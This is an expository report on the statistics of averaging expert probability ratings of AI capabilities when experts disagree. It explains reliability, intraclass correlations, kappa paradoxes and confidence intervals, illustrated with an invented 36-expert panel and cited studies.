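# The precision of averaged expert probability estimates of AI capabilities when the experts disagree

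## Expert ratings of AI capabilities and what their average estimates

An expert rating of AI capability is a specialist's judgement of how likely it is that an AI system can do a particular task, or will be able to do it by some date. Researchers collect ratings from a panel, average them for each task and publish the averages, which economists and policy advisers use as a measure of what AI can do. The experts seldom agree. For the same task, one may put the chance at 10% and another at 90%, which raises doubts about how useful their average is. An average can be precise without being accurate, and vice versa. It is precise if another panel of similar experts would have produced nearly the same number, and accurate if the number is right.

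### What a rating study looks like

Every study of expert ratings needs a list of items, a panel of raters, a scale and a rule for combining the ratings. An item is one task, test question or event. A rater is one person or, in some recent work, one language model that judges the items. The rule is usually the arithmetic mean, though some surveys report the median. The panel average is the combined rating of one item over all its raters.

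*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) is a large study of this kind. It covers 844 tasks that people do on computers, such as a credit analyst's assessment of a loan's risk, taken from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Fifty-two AI researchers and practitioners scored how far current AI could automate the tasks, from 1 to 5. At least two experts scored each task independently.

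In other studies, experts rate the probability that AI can do the item, as a number from 0 to 1 or a percentage. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings before running an experiment. They gave an AI agent the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model credits for each, and had people who wrote the original papers grade the results. Beforehand, twelve collaborators estimated the probability that the agent would write a paper worth at least a "weak accept". Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. The median was 30%.

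Labour economists have used expert ratings the longest. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that turn these ratings into measures of how "exposed" each occupation is to AI. In a well-known 2017 study, Frey and Osborne had machine-learning experts label a selection of occupations as automatable or not, then trained a classifier on those labels to cover the rest. Any error in the experts' labels could therefore spread to occupations no expert had looked at. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses language models as the raters. Its prompt asks for the probability that a task falls into each of several exposure levels, one of which requires a language model alone to cut the task's time by at least 25%.

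Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems on which researchers can score an AI system directly, have limits that give researchers a reason to ask experts as well. Baret, Révai and colleagues explain that the OECD at first relied on computer scientists' judgement because benchmarks often cover narrow tasks, have not been combined into broad areas a policymaker would recognise, and miss some skills that matter in people. Kirgis and colleagues add that automatic scoring only works where a program can check the answer, which excludes work such as deciding what evidence would settle a research question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score near the ceiling and the test can no longer separate them. They also note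 that test questions leak into training data.

These are decent reasons, but the experts still rely on benchmarks. The OECD's raters kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, and the project eventually began using the direct measures instead. An expert's rating is often a benchmark score plus a guess about how far that score carries over to the task. Making that guess takes expertise, and much of the disagreement presumably comes from it too.

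### Rating the present and forecasting

Disagreement among experts means something different when the question is "Can AI do this now?" than when it is the similar-looking "Will AI do this by 2030?"

A question about what AI can do now already has an answer, which someone could in principle find by building the system and testing it. If one expert says 0.1 and another says 0.9, at least one of them lacks some information, or they have understood the task differently. Baret and colleagues accordingly describe rating current AI as "not primarily a forecasting task", and they hoped for consensus. But no one person can keep up with the thousands of published results, and what AI "can" do also depends on how people use it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), language models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A rater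 who had seen only the results of a plain prompt would have underestimated the same models.

The outcome of a forecast can't be looked up yet, so even a perfectly informed expert may believe the probability is 0.4. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports how much of the variation in forecasts comes from this kind of uncertainty. For many questions, its panel of 339 experts gave a range of possible values as well as a best guess. Across those questions, 49% of the variation was uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% was disagreement between them. About half of the variation could therefore have remained even if the experts had talked until they all gave identical answers.

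Forecasts have the advantage that they can eventually be checked against what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a later round of the same panel, open from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question concerned a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The benchmark measures the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

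That episode also complicates ratings of current AI, because AI had changed before the last questionnaires came in. A rating of what AI can do now therefore needs a date. Kirgis and colleagues told their respondents to answer for AI agents as of June 2026. Shao and colleagues gathered their ratings in the first five months of 2025, so those ratings describe only the AI of early 2025.

### Spread, precision, agreement and validity

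If three raters give one item 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5. The variance measures how far the ratings lie from the mean. It is the sum of the squared distances from the mean (0.09 + 0 + 0.09 = 0.18) divided by one less than the number of raters, which gives 0.18 / 2 = 0.09. Dividing by three would make the spread look too small, because the mean comes from the same three ratings. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 0.30, and is in the same units as the ratings.

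The standard deviation describes the raters. The standard error describes their average: it is the typical distance between a panel average and the average that the whole population of such experts would give. For raters drawn independently from that population,

standard error = standard deviation / √(number of raters).

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* gives a medical example of 36 people whose fasting blood sugar averages 106 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 30. The standard error of the mean is therefore 30 / √36 = 5 mg/dL. Across 10,000 repetitions of the study, the means had a standard deviation of 5.01, so a single study was enough to estimate how much the mean would vary from one study to the next.

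A 95% confidence interval is a range around the sample's average, calculated by a method whose ranges include the population's average in 95 out of 100 repeated studies. It extends roughly two standard errors to each side, so the blood-sugar interval runs from about 96 to 116. The half-width is half the interval's length, 10 in this case, which people write as "plus or minus 10".

As a panel grows, the standard deviation of the experts' answers stays about the same, since new experts disagree as much as the old ones did, but the standard error of their average shrinks. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gives an example in a table. On the item about AI serving as a therapist, 270 AI researchers split 54% to 46% between two possible answers, close to the most disagreement possible with two answers. The 95% interval for the 54% runs only from 48% to 60%. That estimate is fairly precise,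 but the interval includes 50%, so it is still unclear which answer most researchers would give.

Readers can misread charts on this point. Murphy and colleagues plot bands that cover the middle half of their experts' forecasts, and they warn that the bands "are not confidence intervals". A wide band shows that the experts disagree, and it would stay wide with ten times as many experts.

*Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical, and reliability as the ability of the ratings to tell the rated objects apart. If one rater always answers 0.2 lower than another, the two never agree, yet both separate the easy items from the hard ones equally well. If everyone rates every item at about 0.9, agreement is nearly perfect but reliability is close to zero, because the small differences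 that remain are mostly noise. Reliability is therefore the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the items.

Published studies often report a single coefficient for how much the experts agree. Shao and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.539 for their experts' ratings of AI capability, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This alpha describes agreement between individual ratings and does not measure the precision of their averages.

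A rating is valid if it measures what the researchers want it to measure. Experts asked whether a system could do a job might unknowingly rate how impressive its demonstration looked instead. Their ratings would then be invalid, even if the experts agreed closely and sorted the items consistently.

### Three targets for one average

A panel average of 0.62 can estimate what experts in general think, how an item ranks among other items, or what AI can actually do. Researchers do not always specify which one they mean, and disagreement among the experts weakens each estimate in a different way.

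The mean opinion of the expert population is the easiest target to estimate, and it is the one Murphy and colleagues choose, since their stated goal is a clear summary of expert views. Disagreement makes this estimate less precise only by increasing its standard error, which more raters reduce. It can still matter when there are few raters. Kirgis and colleagues recall that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, twice had two separate committees review the same papers, and the committees reached different verdicts on about a quarter of them. The standard error also accounts only for chance in which raters are sampled. The twelve people who rated the research agent were all coauthors of the study, so their answers estimate the opinion of people like them.

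Some disagreement among experts does not affect the order of the items from easy to hard for AI. Rater severity is a rater's tendency to rate all items higher or lower than other raters do. If every rater rates every item, a severe rater lowers all the averages by the same amount and the order does not change. Disagreement about particular items makes the order less certain, as when one expert finds a legal task easier than a design task and another thinks the reverse. This effect is larger when the items are close in difficulty. Severity can also change the order when different experts rate different items. In a study with only two or three raters per task, a task can look hard just because its raters were severe.

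The truth about AI is the hardest thing for the average rating to estimate, and the amount of disagreement among experts is a poor guide to how accurate that average is. When experts disagree widely about a present fact, many of their ratings must be well off, but the errors may cancel in the average. Close agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the experts may share an error. In the survey by Kirgis and colleagues, 9 of 11 respondents expected the research agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, but the agents got past every technical obstacle except one software bug. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that averaging a crowd's judgements can eliminate individual errors but not a bias that affects the whole crowd.

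Checking a probability against the truth also takes many items. The authors who graded the agents' two papers rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6. Those results fit a median forecast of a 30% chance of success, but they would have fitted 10% or 50% nearly as well. Sarma and colleagues point out that experts have no track record to check on the largest questions, such as when AI will match people at most work.

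### The running example

The running example in this report is an invented panel of 36 experts. Each expert rates the same 50 items by giving the probability that current AI can do each one.

Experts' ratings of a typical item have a standard deviation of 0.30, so it is not unusual for one expert to answer 0.3 and another 0.9. Of the variance of 0.09, 0.03 comes from differences in severity, meaning that some experts tend to give lower ratings than others on every item. The remaining 0.06 comes from differing views about the particular item and from experts' inconsistency. Across items, the true averages, meaning those that the whole population of such experts would give, have a standard deviation of 0.15. These are true averages of expert opinion, which may itself be wrong.

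| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Raters, on one item | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| – from rater severity | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| – from everything else | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Items, in their true averages | 0.0225 | 0.15 |

The variance between raters is four times the variance between items. Two randomly chosen experts typically differ by about 0.42 on the same item, while the true averages of two randomly chosen items typically differ by about 0.21. A critic could reasonably say that a rating from this panel depends more on who gave it than on which task it concerns, and that averaging only hides the disagreement. A defender could reply that the average of 36 ratings has a standard error of 0.30/√36 = 0.05, a third of the 0.15 standard deviation between items. Both sides' arithmetic is correct, which leaves open whether the panel is informative.

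## Why an average can be reliable when single raters disagree

The critic of the 36-expert panel is talking about a single rating, while the defender is talking about the average of all 36. We can compare the two by their reliability, which is the share of the variance that comes from differences between the items. In the running example, reliability is 0.20 for a single rating and 0.90 for the average.

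### Taking a rating apart

Suppose an expert gives some task a probability of 0.75. That number is a sum of four parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater severity + remainder.

The overall mean is the average over all items and all experts in the population, say 0.55. The item effect is the difference between this item's true average and the overall mean, say +0.15 for a fairly easy task. This expert's severity is, say, −0.10. The remainder is the part of the expert's estimate that these three numbers don't account for, so if the estimate is 0.75, the remainder is +0.15. When each expert rates each item only once, nobody can separate the expert's particular view of the task from plain inconsistency (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*).

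If the parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up. In the running example they are 0.0225 for items, 0.03 for severity and 0.06 for the remainder, which makes 0.1125 in total. Single-rater reliability is the items' share of that:

r1 = 0.0225 / 0.1125 = 0.20.

In a real study these components are unknown, but the table of ratings is enough to estimate them. The variance of what remains after subtracting from each rating the value predicted from its item's average and its rater's average estimates the remainder, 0.06. The variance of the 50 panel averages, about 0.0242, slightly overestimates the variance between items because it includes 1/36 of the remainder variance. Subtracting 0.06/36 leaves 0.0225. Similarly, subtracting 0.06/50 from the variance of the 36 raters' own averages gives the severity component.

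### The Spearman–Brown formula

When k raters rate an item, its item effect is in every one of the ratings, so averaging leaves it whole. Severities and remainders differ from rater to rater and partly cancel, and their variance in the average falls to one k-th of what it was. The reliability of the average is therefore

Rk = item variance / (item variance + rater variance / k),

where rater variance means severity plus remainder, 0.09 in the example. To write this in terms of r1, set the total variance of a single rating to 1. The item variance is then r1 and the rater variance is 1 − r1. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by k gives

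Rk = k·r1 / (1 + (k − 1)·r1).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. Psychologists first used it to calculate how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions, and here raters take the place of questions.

| Raters (k) | Item variance | Rater variance in the average | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.20 |
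| 2 | 0.0225 | 0.0450 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.0225 | 0.0180 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.0225 | 0.0090 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.0225 | 0.0056 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.90 |

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by repeating a rating study. In WordSim-353, 13 people rated the similarity of the two words in each of 353 pairs, and researchers who use the dataset use only the mean of the 13 ratings. Wong and Paritosh repeated the study twice with new raters, collecting 13 ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two repetitions had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.574, and means of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. They then estimated r1 from just two ratings per pair from one repetition and used the formula to predict the reliability for every panel size up to 13. The predictions closely matched the observed values. Rating word similarity is very different from estimating AI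 capabilities, but the formula concerns only variances, so there is no obvious reason for it to work on one and fail on the other.

Studies that have people rate the work of AI systems often report the reliability of both a single rater and the average. In *A bilingual AI audiologist* (2026), two people rated each simulated consultation, and reliability was 0.57 for one rater and 0.73 for the mean of two. In *PainterBench* (Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender, 2026), crowd workers rated how creative AI-made drawings were. Individual raters agreed at an alpha of only 0.25, while the average of 12 had a reliability of 0.80. The formula reproduces both pairs of numbers. This doesn't test the formula independently, because each pair comes from a single set of ratings, but the examples show how ordinary the gap between single-rater and average reliability is.

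When counselling experts rated simulated sessions with AI, the results were very close to the running example. On one scale, *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) reports a reliability of 0.20 for a single rater and 0.79 for an average of 15 experts. However, only 8 to 10 experts rated each transcript, and according to the paper the 0.79 does not directly describe the transcript averages. For 8 to 10 raters, the formula gives 0.67 to 0.71. The 0.20 is itself uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.39, so any figure calculated from it is uncertain too.

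### Choosing an intraclass correlation

These reliability figures are usually called intraclass correlations, or ICCs. The ICC has several forms, which can give very different values for the same data. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, applied six of them to one table in which four judges rate six targets. They got 0.17, 0.29 and 0.71 for a single judge, and 0.44, 0.62 and 0.91 for the average of four.

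The values differ because the judges differ in severity. They put the targets in much the same order but at very different levels. The reported figures imply a variance of about 2.6 between targets, 5.2 between judges and 1.0 in the remainder. The reliability coefficient is therefore low in a form that counts severity as error and high in one that leaves it out.

Three choices determine the form:

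- One-way or two-way. A one-way ICC is for studies in which every item has its own separate set of raters, so that severity and remainder cannot be told apart. A two-way ICC is for studies in which the same raters rate all the items.
- Absolute agreement or consistency. Agreement counts severity as error and consistency does not.
- Single or average. The first describes one rating, the second the mean of k ratings.

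| Question | Error it includes | Shrout and Fleiss's names | Running example, 1 rater | Running example, 36 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each item has its own raters: how far do scores reflect the items? | Severity and remainder, mixed | ICC(1,1), ICC(1,k) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Same raters throughout: would other raters give the same levels? | Severity and remainder | ICC(2,1), ICC(2,k) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
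| Same raters throughout: would other raters give the same differences between items? | Remainder only | ICC(3,1), ICC(3,k) | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The first two rows have the same values in the running example, but the forms are not interchangeable. The one-way calculation gives values that are too low on average when the same raters rated everything. With only two raters from the running example, the value would be around 0.08 instead of 0.20. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, suggest calculating all three single-rater forms. If the three values are nearly equal, the raters do not differ much in severity. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, the raters do differ in severity, and the one-way value is misleading.

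Statisticians have disagreed over whether consistency should count as reliability. Shrout and Fleiss report that John Bartko, who had worked on these coefficients in the 1960s, held that it never should for raters. MRC CBU's *Intraclass correlations*, a help page from a brain-research unit in Cambridge, also advises against using it. In its example, one rater gives three subjects scores of 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 2, 4 and 6, so consistency is 0.80 but agreement is only 0.46. Shrout and Fleiss disagree with Bartko, citing the case of a study that correlates the ratings with some other variable. If the same judges rate every subject, adding a constant to any judge's scores doesn't change the correlation, so counting differences in severity as error would understate how good the ratings are for that purpose.

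Shrout and Fleiss seem right about this, and the choice depends on what the average is for. The practical rule in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* is that consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated items, but a fixed cut-off requires agreement. An economist who ranks 50 tasks by exposure to AI can use the consistency figure of 0.93. One who counts the tasks with an average above 0.5 should use the agreement figure of 0.90, because a panel that happened to include several severe experts would push some averages below 0.5.

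Ranking by consistency also depends on every rater rating every item, which is seldom practical in studies as large as that of Shao and colleagues. Ten Hove and colleagues show that when the raters vary from item to item, part of the severity variance counts as error even for a ranking, and that this part grows as the overlap between raters shrinks. With no overlap, all of it counts as error, and consistency and agreement are the same. In the running example, the consistency of two-expert averages would be 0.43 if the same two experts rated all 50 items, and 0.33 if each item had its own pair of experts.

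Ten Hove and colleagues also object to the assumption behind Shrout and Fleiss's third form that the judges in the study are the only ones of interest. The experts on a panel are nearly always a sample of the people who could have been on it, and a reliability study is meant to generalise beyond them. Ten Hove and colleagues would keep the distinction between agreement and consistency but treat the raters as a sample in both. This is surely the better reading for AI panels, because nobody who publishes an expert average is interested only in those 36 people.

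### Kappa, alpha and their paradoxes

Many AI papers report Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha instead of an ICC. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) gives the form that many such coefficients share:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is how often two individual ratings of the same item match, or how close they are. Expected agreement is how often they would match by chance, under some model of chance. Because the calculation compares individual ratings, its result describes them too. The formula doesn't include the number of raters, k, so a panel of 200 would get about the same value as a panel of 5 from the same population.

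Wong and Paritosh knew of no version of kappa or alpha for averages. They propose running the study twice and calculating the coefficient between the two sets of averages, as they did with the word pairs. For numerical ratings, alpha is usually close to the single-rater ICC, so it can stand in for the ICC in the Spearman–Brown formula. In the pilot for *PainterBench*, the two were 0.31 and 0.33 for creativity, and 0.41 and 0.42 for how recognisable the drawings were. Using Shao and colleagues' alpha of 0.539 as a rough r1 in the formula gives a reliability of about 0.70 for the average of two experts.

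Reporting both kinds of number together can confuse readers. In *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026), reviewers of three systems had an alpha below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff recommends even for tentative conclusions, but an ICC of 0.888, which the paper calls excellent. The ICC is for averages and ignores differences in raters' severity, while the alpha is for single ratings and counts those differences. Verbal labels such as "poor" and "excellent" add to the confusion because researchers developed them mostly for single ratings. Under a common rule, an r1 below 0.40 is poor. The experts in the running example would get that label, even though the reliability of their average is 0.90. Wong and Paritosh leave open whether averages should have their own cut-offs. They advise reporting both figures, one for the rating process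 and one for the data that people will use.

These coefficients can be surprisingly low even as descriptions of single ratings. Suppose two experts judge whether AI can do each of 100 tasks. Each says yes to 95 and no to five, and they say no to different tasks, so they agree on 90. Two people who each say yes 95% of the time would be expected to agree by chance on a proportion 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 of tasks. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, slightly below the value of 0 that indicates chance agreement.

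This "kappa paradox" occurs regularly in real studies. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and on all 14 for the other. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026), experts checked AI answers about the European Union. They agreed 74% of the time on whether an answer was free of hallucinations, but Fleiss' kappa was negative. *Exposía* (2026) finds the same with Krippendorff's alpha, which drops below zero when a few rare exceptions fall on different items.

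Einarsson and colleagues rely instead on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient whose chance baseline does not rise when one answer dominates. For the two experts above, AC1's baseline is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095, and the coefficient is 0.89. The same answers therefore give −0.05 with kappa and 0.89 with AC1, because the two coefficients model chance agreement differently. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites Vach and Gerke's warning that AC1 and kappa are not interchangeable, because they estimate different quantities.

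The low kappa does reflect a real disagreement, though. The two experts never agreed on which tasks AI cannot do, so their answers are useless for identifying those tasks. They do agree that AI can do roughly 95% of the list. The appropriate coefficient depends on whether a reader wants to identify the exceptions or estimate the overall share.

The ICC also falls when the items are alike. If the same 36 experts in the running example rated more similar tasks, whose true averages had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the item variance would fall to 0.0025, r1 would fall to 0.03 and the reliability of the average would fall from 0.90 to 0.50. The standard error of each average would still be 0.05, so the averages would show what experts think of any one task as precisely as before. They would be less reliable for putting the tasks in order, because half of the variance among them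 would be noise. With more varied tasks, at a standard deviation of 0.30, the same experts would reach an r1 of 0.50 and an average reliability of 0.97. A published r1 therefore depends on the set of items as much as on the raters.

A low coefficient can be a real warning. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of AI-written analyses, and the ICC was −0.15 for one rating and −0.36 for the average of two. An ICC estimate can be negative because researchers calculate the item variance by subtraction, which can give a result below zero when the sample is small and the items are similar. Averaging did not help. The two experts typically differed by 0.67 points, more than the 0.39-point advantage the study found for agents with added skills. The paper sensibly treats its averages as descriptive only. Judging a low r1 requires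 knowing how many ratings went into each average, how different the items were and what the average will be used to decide.

### The unit that the average describes

Each average so far has combined several raters' estimates of one item. Reports on AI and work usually average again, over all the tasks in an occupation or all the occupations in a sector, and reliability can differ greatly between these levels.

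*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) gives figures for several levels of the same data. The paper mainly tests language models as raters, but the human ratings are what matter here. They come from a survey by Mertens and colleagues in which people in the United States rated AI responses to tasks from O\*NET occupations in which they reported experience. On the main nine-point scale, 1 means that the response needs complete rework, 7 that it is just good enough to use without edits, and 9 that it is of superior quality. The full set has 45,796 ratings, and the reliability analysis uses a test portion of 4,501.

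Each response has only one rating, so Lyu and Thompson could not calculate r1 for responses and used the split-half method instead. They randomly divided the raters within each occupation into two halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across occupations. The median correlation over 200 repetitions was 0.049. Half the raters give a less reliable average than all of them, and the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 corrects for that: 2 × 0.049 / 1.049 = 0.093. In the running example, the same procedure would give a correlation of about 0.87 between two halves of 18 experts and a corrected value of 0.93.

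| What each average describes | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|
| One task | 0.065 |
| One occupation | 0.093 |
| One job family (a group of related occupations) | 0.731 |

Based on these figures, the same ratings would give a fairly reliable ranking of job families by how well AI does their work, but a ranking of occupations would be nearly all noise.

The difference lies mostly in how much data each average contains. Of the 307 occupations with at least five ratings, 70 were excluded from the calculation because each had ratings from only one worker. The median occupation had two concrete task examples. The 22 job families have about 200 ratings each on average, from many workers and many tasks. Families differ less from one another than occupations do, accounting for 2.7% of the variance in ratings against 14.5% for occupations, but much of that 14.5% arises because averages of a few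 ratings differ by chance. Pooling ratings into families reduces this noise by a larger proportion than it reduces the real differences.

Lyu and Thompson caution that the split-half figures mix disagreement between raters with chance differences in the tasks each half contained, so a low value doesn't show that workers would disagree about the same response. Testing that would require repeated ratings of the same responses. They also caution that the occupation estimate is uncertain. The interval for the uncorrected correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, and a separate random split gave a corrected value of 0.100. They use the workers' ratings as a benchmark for other ratings, but don't claim that the workers' ratings are the objective truth about the responses. The family figure also warrants caution because it rests on at most 21 families with enough ratings to use.

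Low reliability also limits how strongly the averages can correlate with other measures. Under the classical assumptions, a measure with reliability R can correlate with the error-free version of itself at no more than √R. For the occupation averages, R is 0.093, so the ceiling is about 0.30. If these averages barely correlate with wages or with another exposure index, noise may be the entire reason. Lyu and Thompson add that this ceiling depends on the assumptions and is not universal.

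A study of expert probability ratings should calculate reliability for the same unit as its headline result. If that result is a chart of occupations, high reliability for job families would not support it. High reliability for single tasks would not guarantee a good occupation average either if the study had sampled only two of the occupation's tasks.

### What the formula assumes

The Spearman–Brown formula works only if the raters are exchangeable, meaning that they are all draws from the same population. If a research team adds 26 people who know little about AI to its ten specialists, the average will not reach the reliability of 0.90 that the specialists' r1 predicts, because the newcomers' remainders are probably larger. Exchangeability also fails when experts fall into camps that interpret the question differently, as in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental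 Health AI* (2026), where one rater's high scores systematically coincided with another's low ones.

The remainders also have to be independent. If the 36 experts came from six research groups of six, and everyone gave their group leader's answer, the panel would contain only six separate opinions, and its reliability would be 0.60, the formula's value for six raters. Discussion before the experts answer can also make the remainders less independent, though to a lesser degree, and so can a benchmark result that half of the panel has seen.

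Errors common to every expert are worse, because the calculation counts them as real differences between items. Suppose that all experts overrate tasks for which they have seen an impressive demonstration. A second panel from the same population would overrate the same tasks, so the bias is part of the item effect. If this bias made up half of the item variance, r1 would still be 0.20 and the average of 36 experts would still have a reliability of 0.90, but half of the reliable variance in that average would come from the bias. If every expert rated every task 0.2 too high, none of the coefficients would change, because adding a constant to all the ratings does not change any variance.

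## The confidence interval around a panel average

A confidence interval shows, in the units of the ratings, how far the average for one task might move if another 36 experts rated it. A reliability of 0.90 shows only that the panel separates its items well. The interval is simple to calculate for one item, but it gets harder when a study averages or compares many items, because each expert's rating habits affect all of them.

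### One item, step by step

Suppose the 36 experts' ratings of one task add up to 22.32.

1. The mean is m = 22.32 / 36 = 0.62.
2. The standard deviation of the ratings around that mean is s = 0.30.
3. The standard error is s/√n = 0.30/√36 = 0.05.
4. The half-width is the standard error times a multiplier, t, which is 2.03 for 36 raters. That gives 0.10, so the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.72.

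The researchers use a t multiplier instead of 1.96 because they know only how widely opinion varies in their sample, not among all such experts. If the panel happens to agree more closely than those experts do, s is too small. The t multiplier allows for this, and it grows as the panel shrinks, from 2.26 for ten raters to 2.78 for five and 12.7 for two. For ten raters with the same standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error is 0.095 and the half-width is 0.21.

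With two raters, the fewest that Shao and colleagues used for a task, the interval is too wide to be useful. If two experts score a task 3 and 4 on the five-point scale, s is 0.71, the standard error is 0.5 and the half-width is 6.4 points, which is more than the four points between the lowest and highest possible scores. The interval is this wide because two answers give little information about how much experts in general would differ. Researchers can get a better interval by assuming that the spread is similar for all tasks and estimating it from all of them together, which brings the multiplier close to 2. In this study, that estimate of the spread would probably be too small, because Shao and colleagues arranged additional reviews to keep the standard deviation of each task's ratings at 1 or less.

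A half-width of 0.10 may look poor beside a reliability of 0.90, but both come from the same error variance of 0.0025. Reliability compares that variance with the 0.0225 between items, while the interval reports the error on its own. The two are linked by

standard error = standard deviation between items × √((1 − Rk) / Rk),

which is 0.15 × √(0.10/0.90) = 0.05. At a reliability of 0.90 the standard error is always a third of the standard deviation between items. In the running example, where the overall mean is 0.55, most tasks have true averages between about 0.26 and 0.84. That range is nearly three times as wide as the interval. The panel can tell an easy task from a hard one, but it can't tell whether a task at 0.62 is easier than one at 0.58.

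### What is special about probabilities

If the experts' probability ratings have mean m, their standard deviation can't exceed √(m(1 − m)), apart from a tiny correction for dividing by n − 1. This is because any number x between 0 and 1 satisfies x² ≤ x, so the mean of the squared ratings is at most m. The variance is the mean of the squares minus m², so it is at most m − m², which equals m(1 − m). The standard deviation reaches its limit only if every expert answers 0 or 1.

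| Panel average | Largest possible s | Widest possible half-width, 36 raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | ±0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | ±0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | ±0.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | ±0.07 |

A reader who knows only a published average and the number of raters can use this limit on the spread to work out the widest possible confidence interval. With 36 experts, the half-width is never more than about 0.17, however much they disagree. The limit also means that an item averaging 0.95 must have a smaller spread than the running example's 0.30, which is typical for items in the middle of the scale.

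Ratings also cluster at round numbers, especially 0, 0.5 and 1. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers how much AI progress would have been lost if various inputs, such as computing power, had been halved. They got many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question. Clustering does little harm to the interval for a large panel, because s measures the spread of the ratings whatever the shape of their distribution. In a small panel, it can make the interval far too narrow. If ten experts all answer 1, then s is 0 and the interval has no width, even though an eleventh expert might disagree.

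Less extreme cases produce intervals that extend beyond the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose that seven of ten experts answer 1, two answer 0.9 and one answers 0.5. The mean is 0.93, s is 0.157, and the t interval runs from 0.82 to 1.04. Cutting it off at 1 removes the impossible values, but the main problem remains because the interval is calculated symmetrically around the mean, even though ratings can fall much further below the mean than above it.

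### Other ways to calculate the interval

The bootstrap replaces the formula with a simulation. A computer draws 36 raters at random from the panel of 36, with replacement, so some are drawn more than once and others not at all. It averages their ratings, repeats the draw thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues drew 10,000 such samples of their respondents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), another survey of AI researchers, did the same for a group median.

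*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 draws when accuracy matters, but no number of draws makes up for a small panel. The simple bootstrap interval is too narrow for two reasons. Resampled raters vary less than new ones would, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the interval lacks the t multiplier's allowance for error in estimating the spread. With ten raters from the running example, its half-width is about 0.18 instead of 0.21. A 95% interval should miss the population's average 2.5% of the time on each side. According to Hesterberg, the two defects raise this to 7.7% with five observations, 4.8% with ten and 3.0% with 40, so a nominal 95% interval from ten raters contains the population's average only about 90% of the time.

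When ratings are skewed, with a long tail on one side, a good interval has to reach further towards that tail, because the sample may have missed the people in it. Hesterberg calculates that for one standard skewed distribution, the t interval needs at least 5,000 observations before its error rate on each side is within a tenth of the intended 2.5%. That is a very strict standard, and few readers of an AI survey would care whether an interval missed 2.5% or 3% of the time. But the usual rule that 30 observations are enough is still unsafe for items near 0 or 1.

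An interval calculated in log-odds accounts for skew and stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which ranges from minus infinity to plus infinity. The analyst converts the mean m to log-odds, divides the mean's standard error by m(1 − m), applies the t multiplier and converts the ends of the interval back to probabilities. For the ten experts with a mean of 0.93, this gives 0.70 to 0.99, which extends further below the mean than above it. For the 36 experts with a mean of 0.62, it gives 0.51 to 0.72, almost the same as before.

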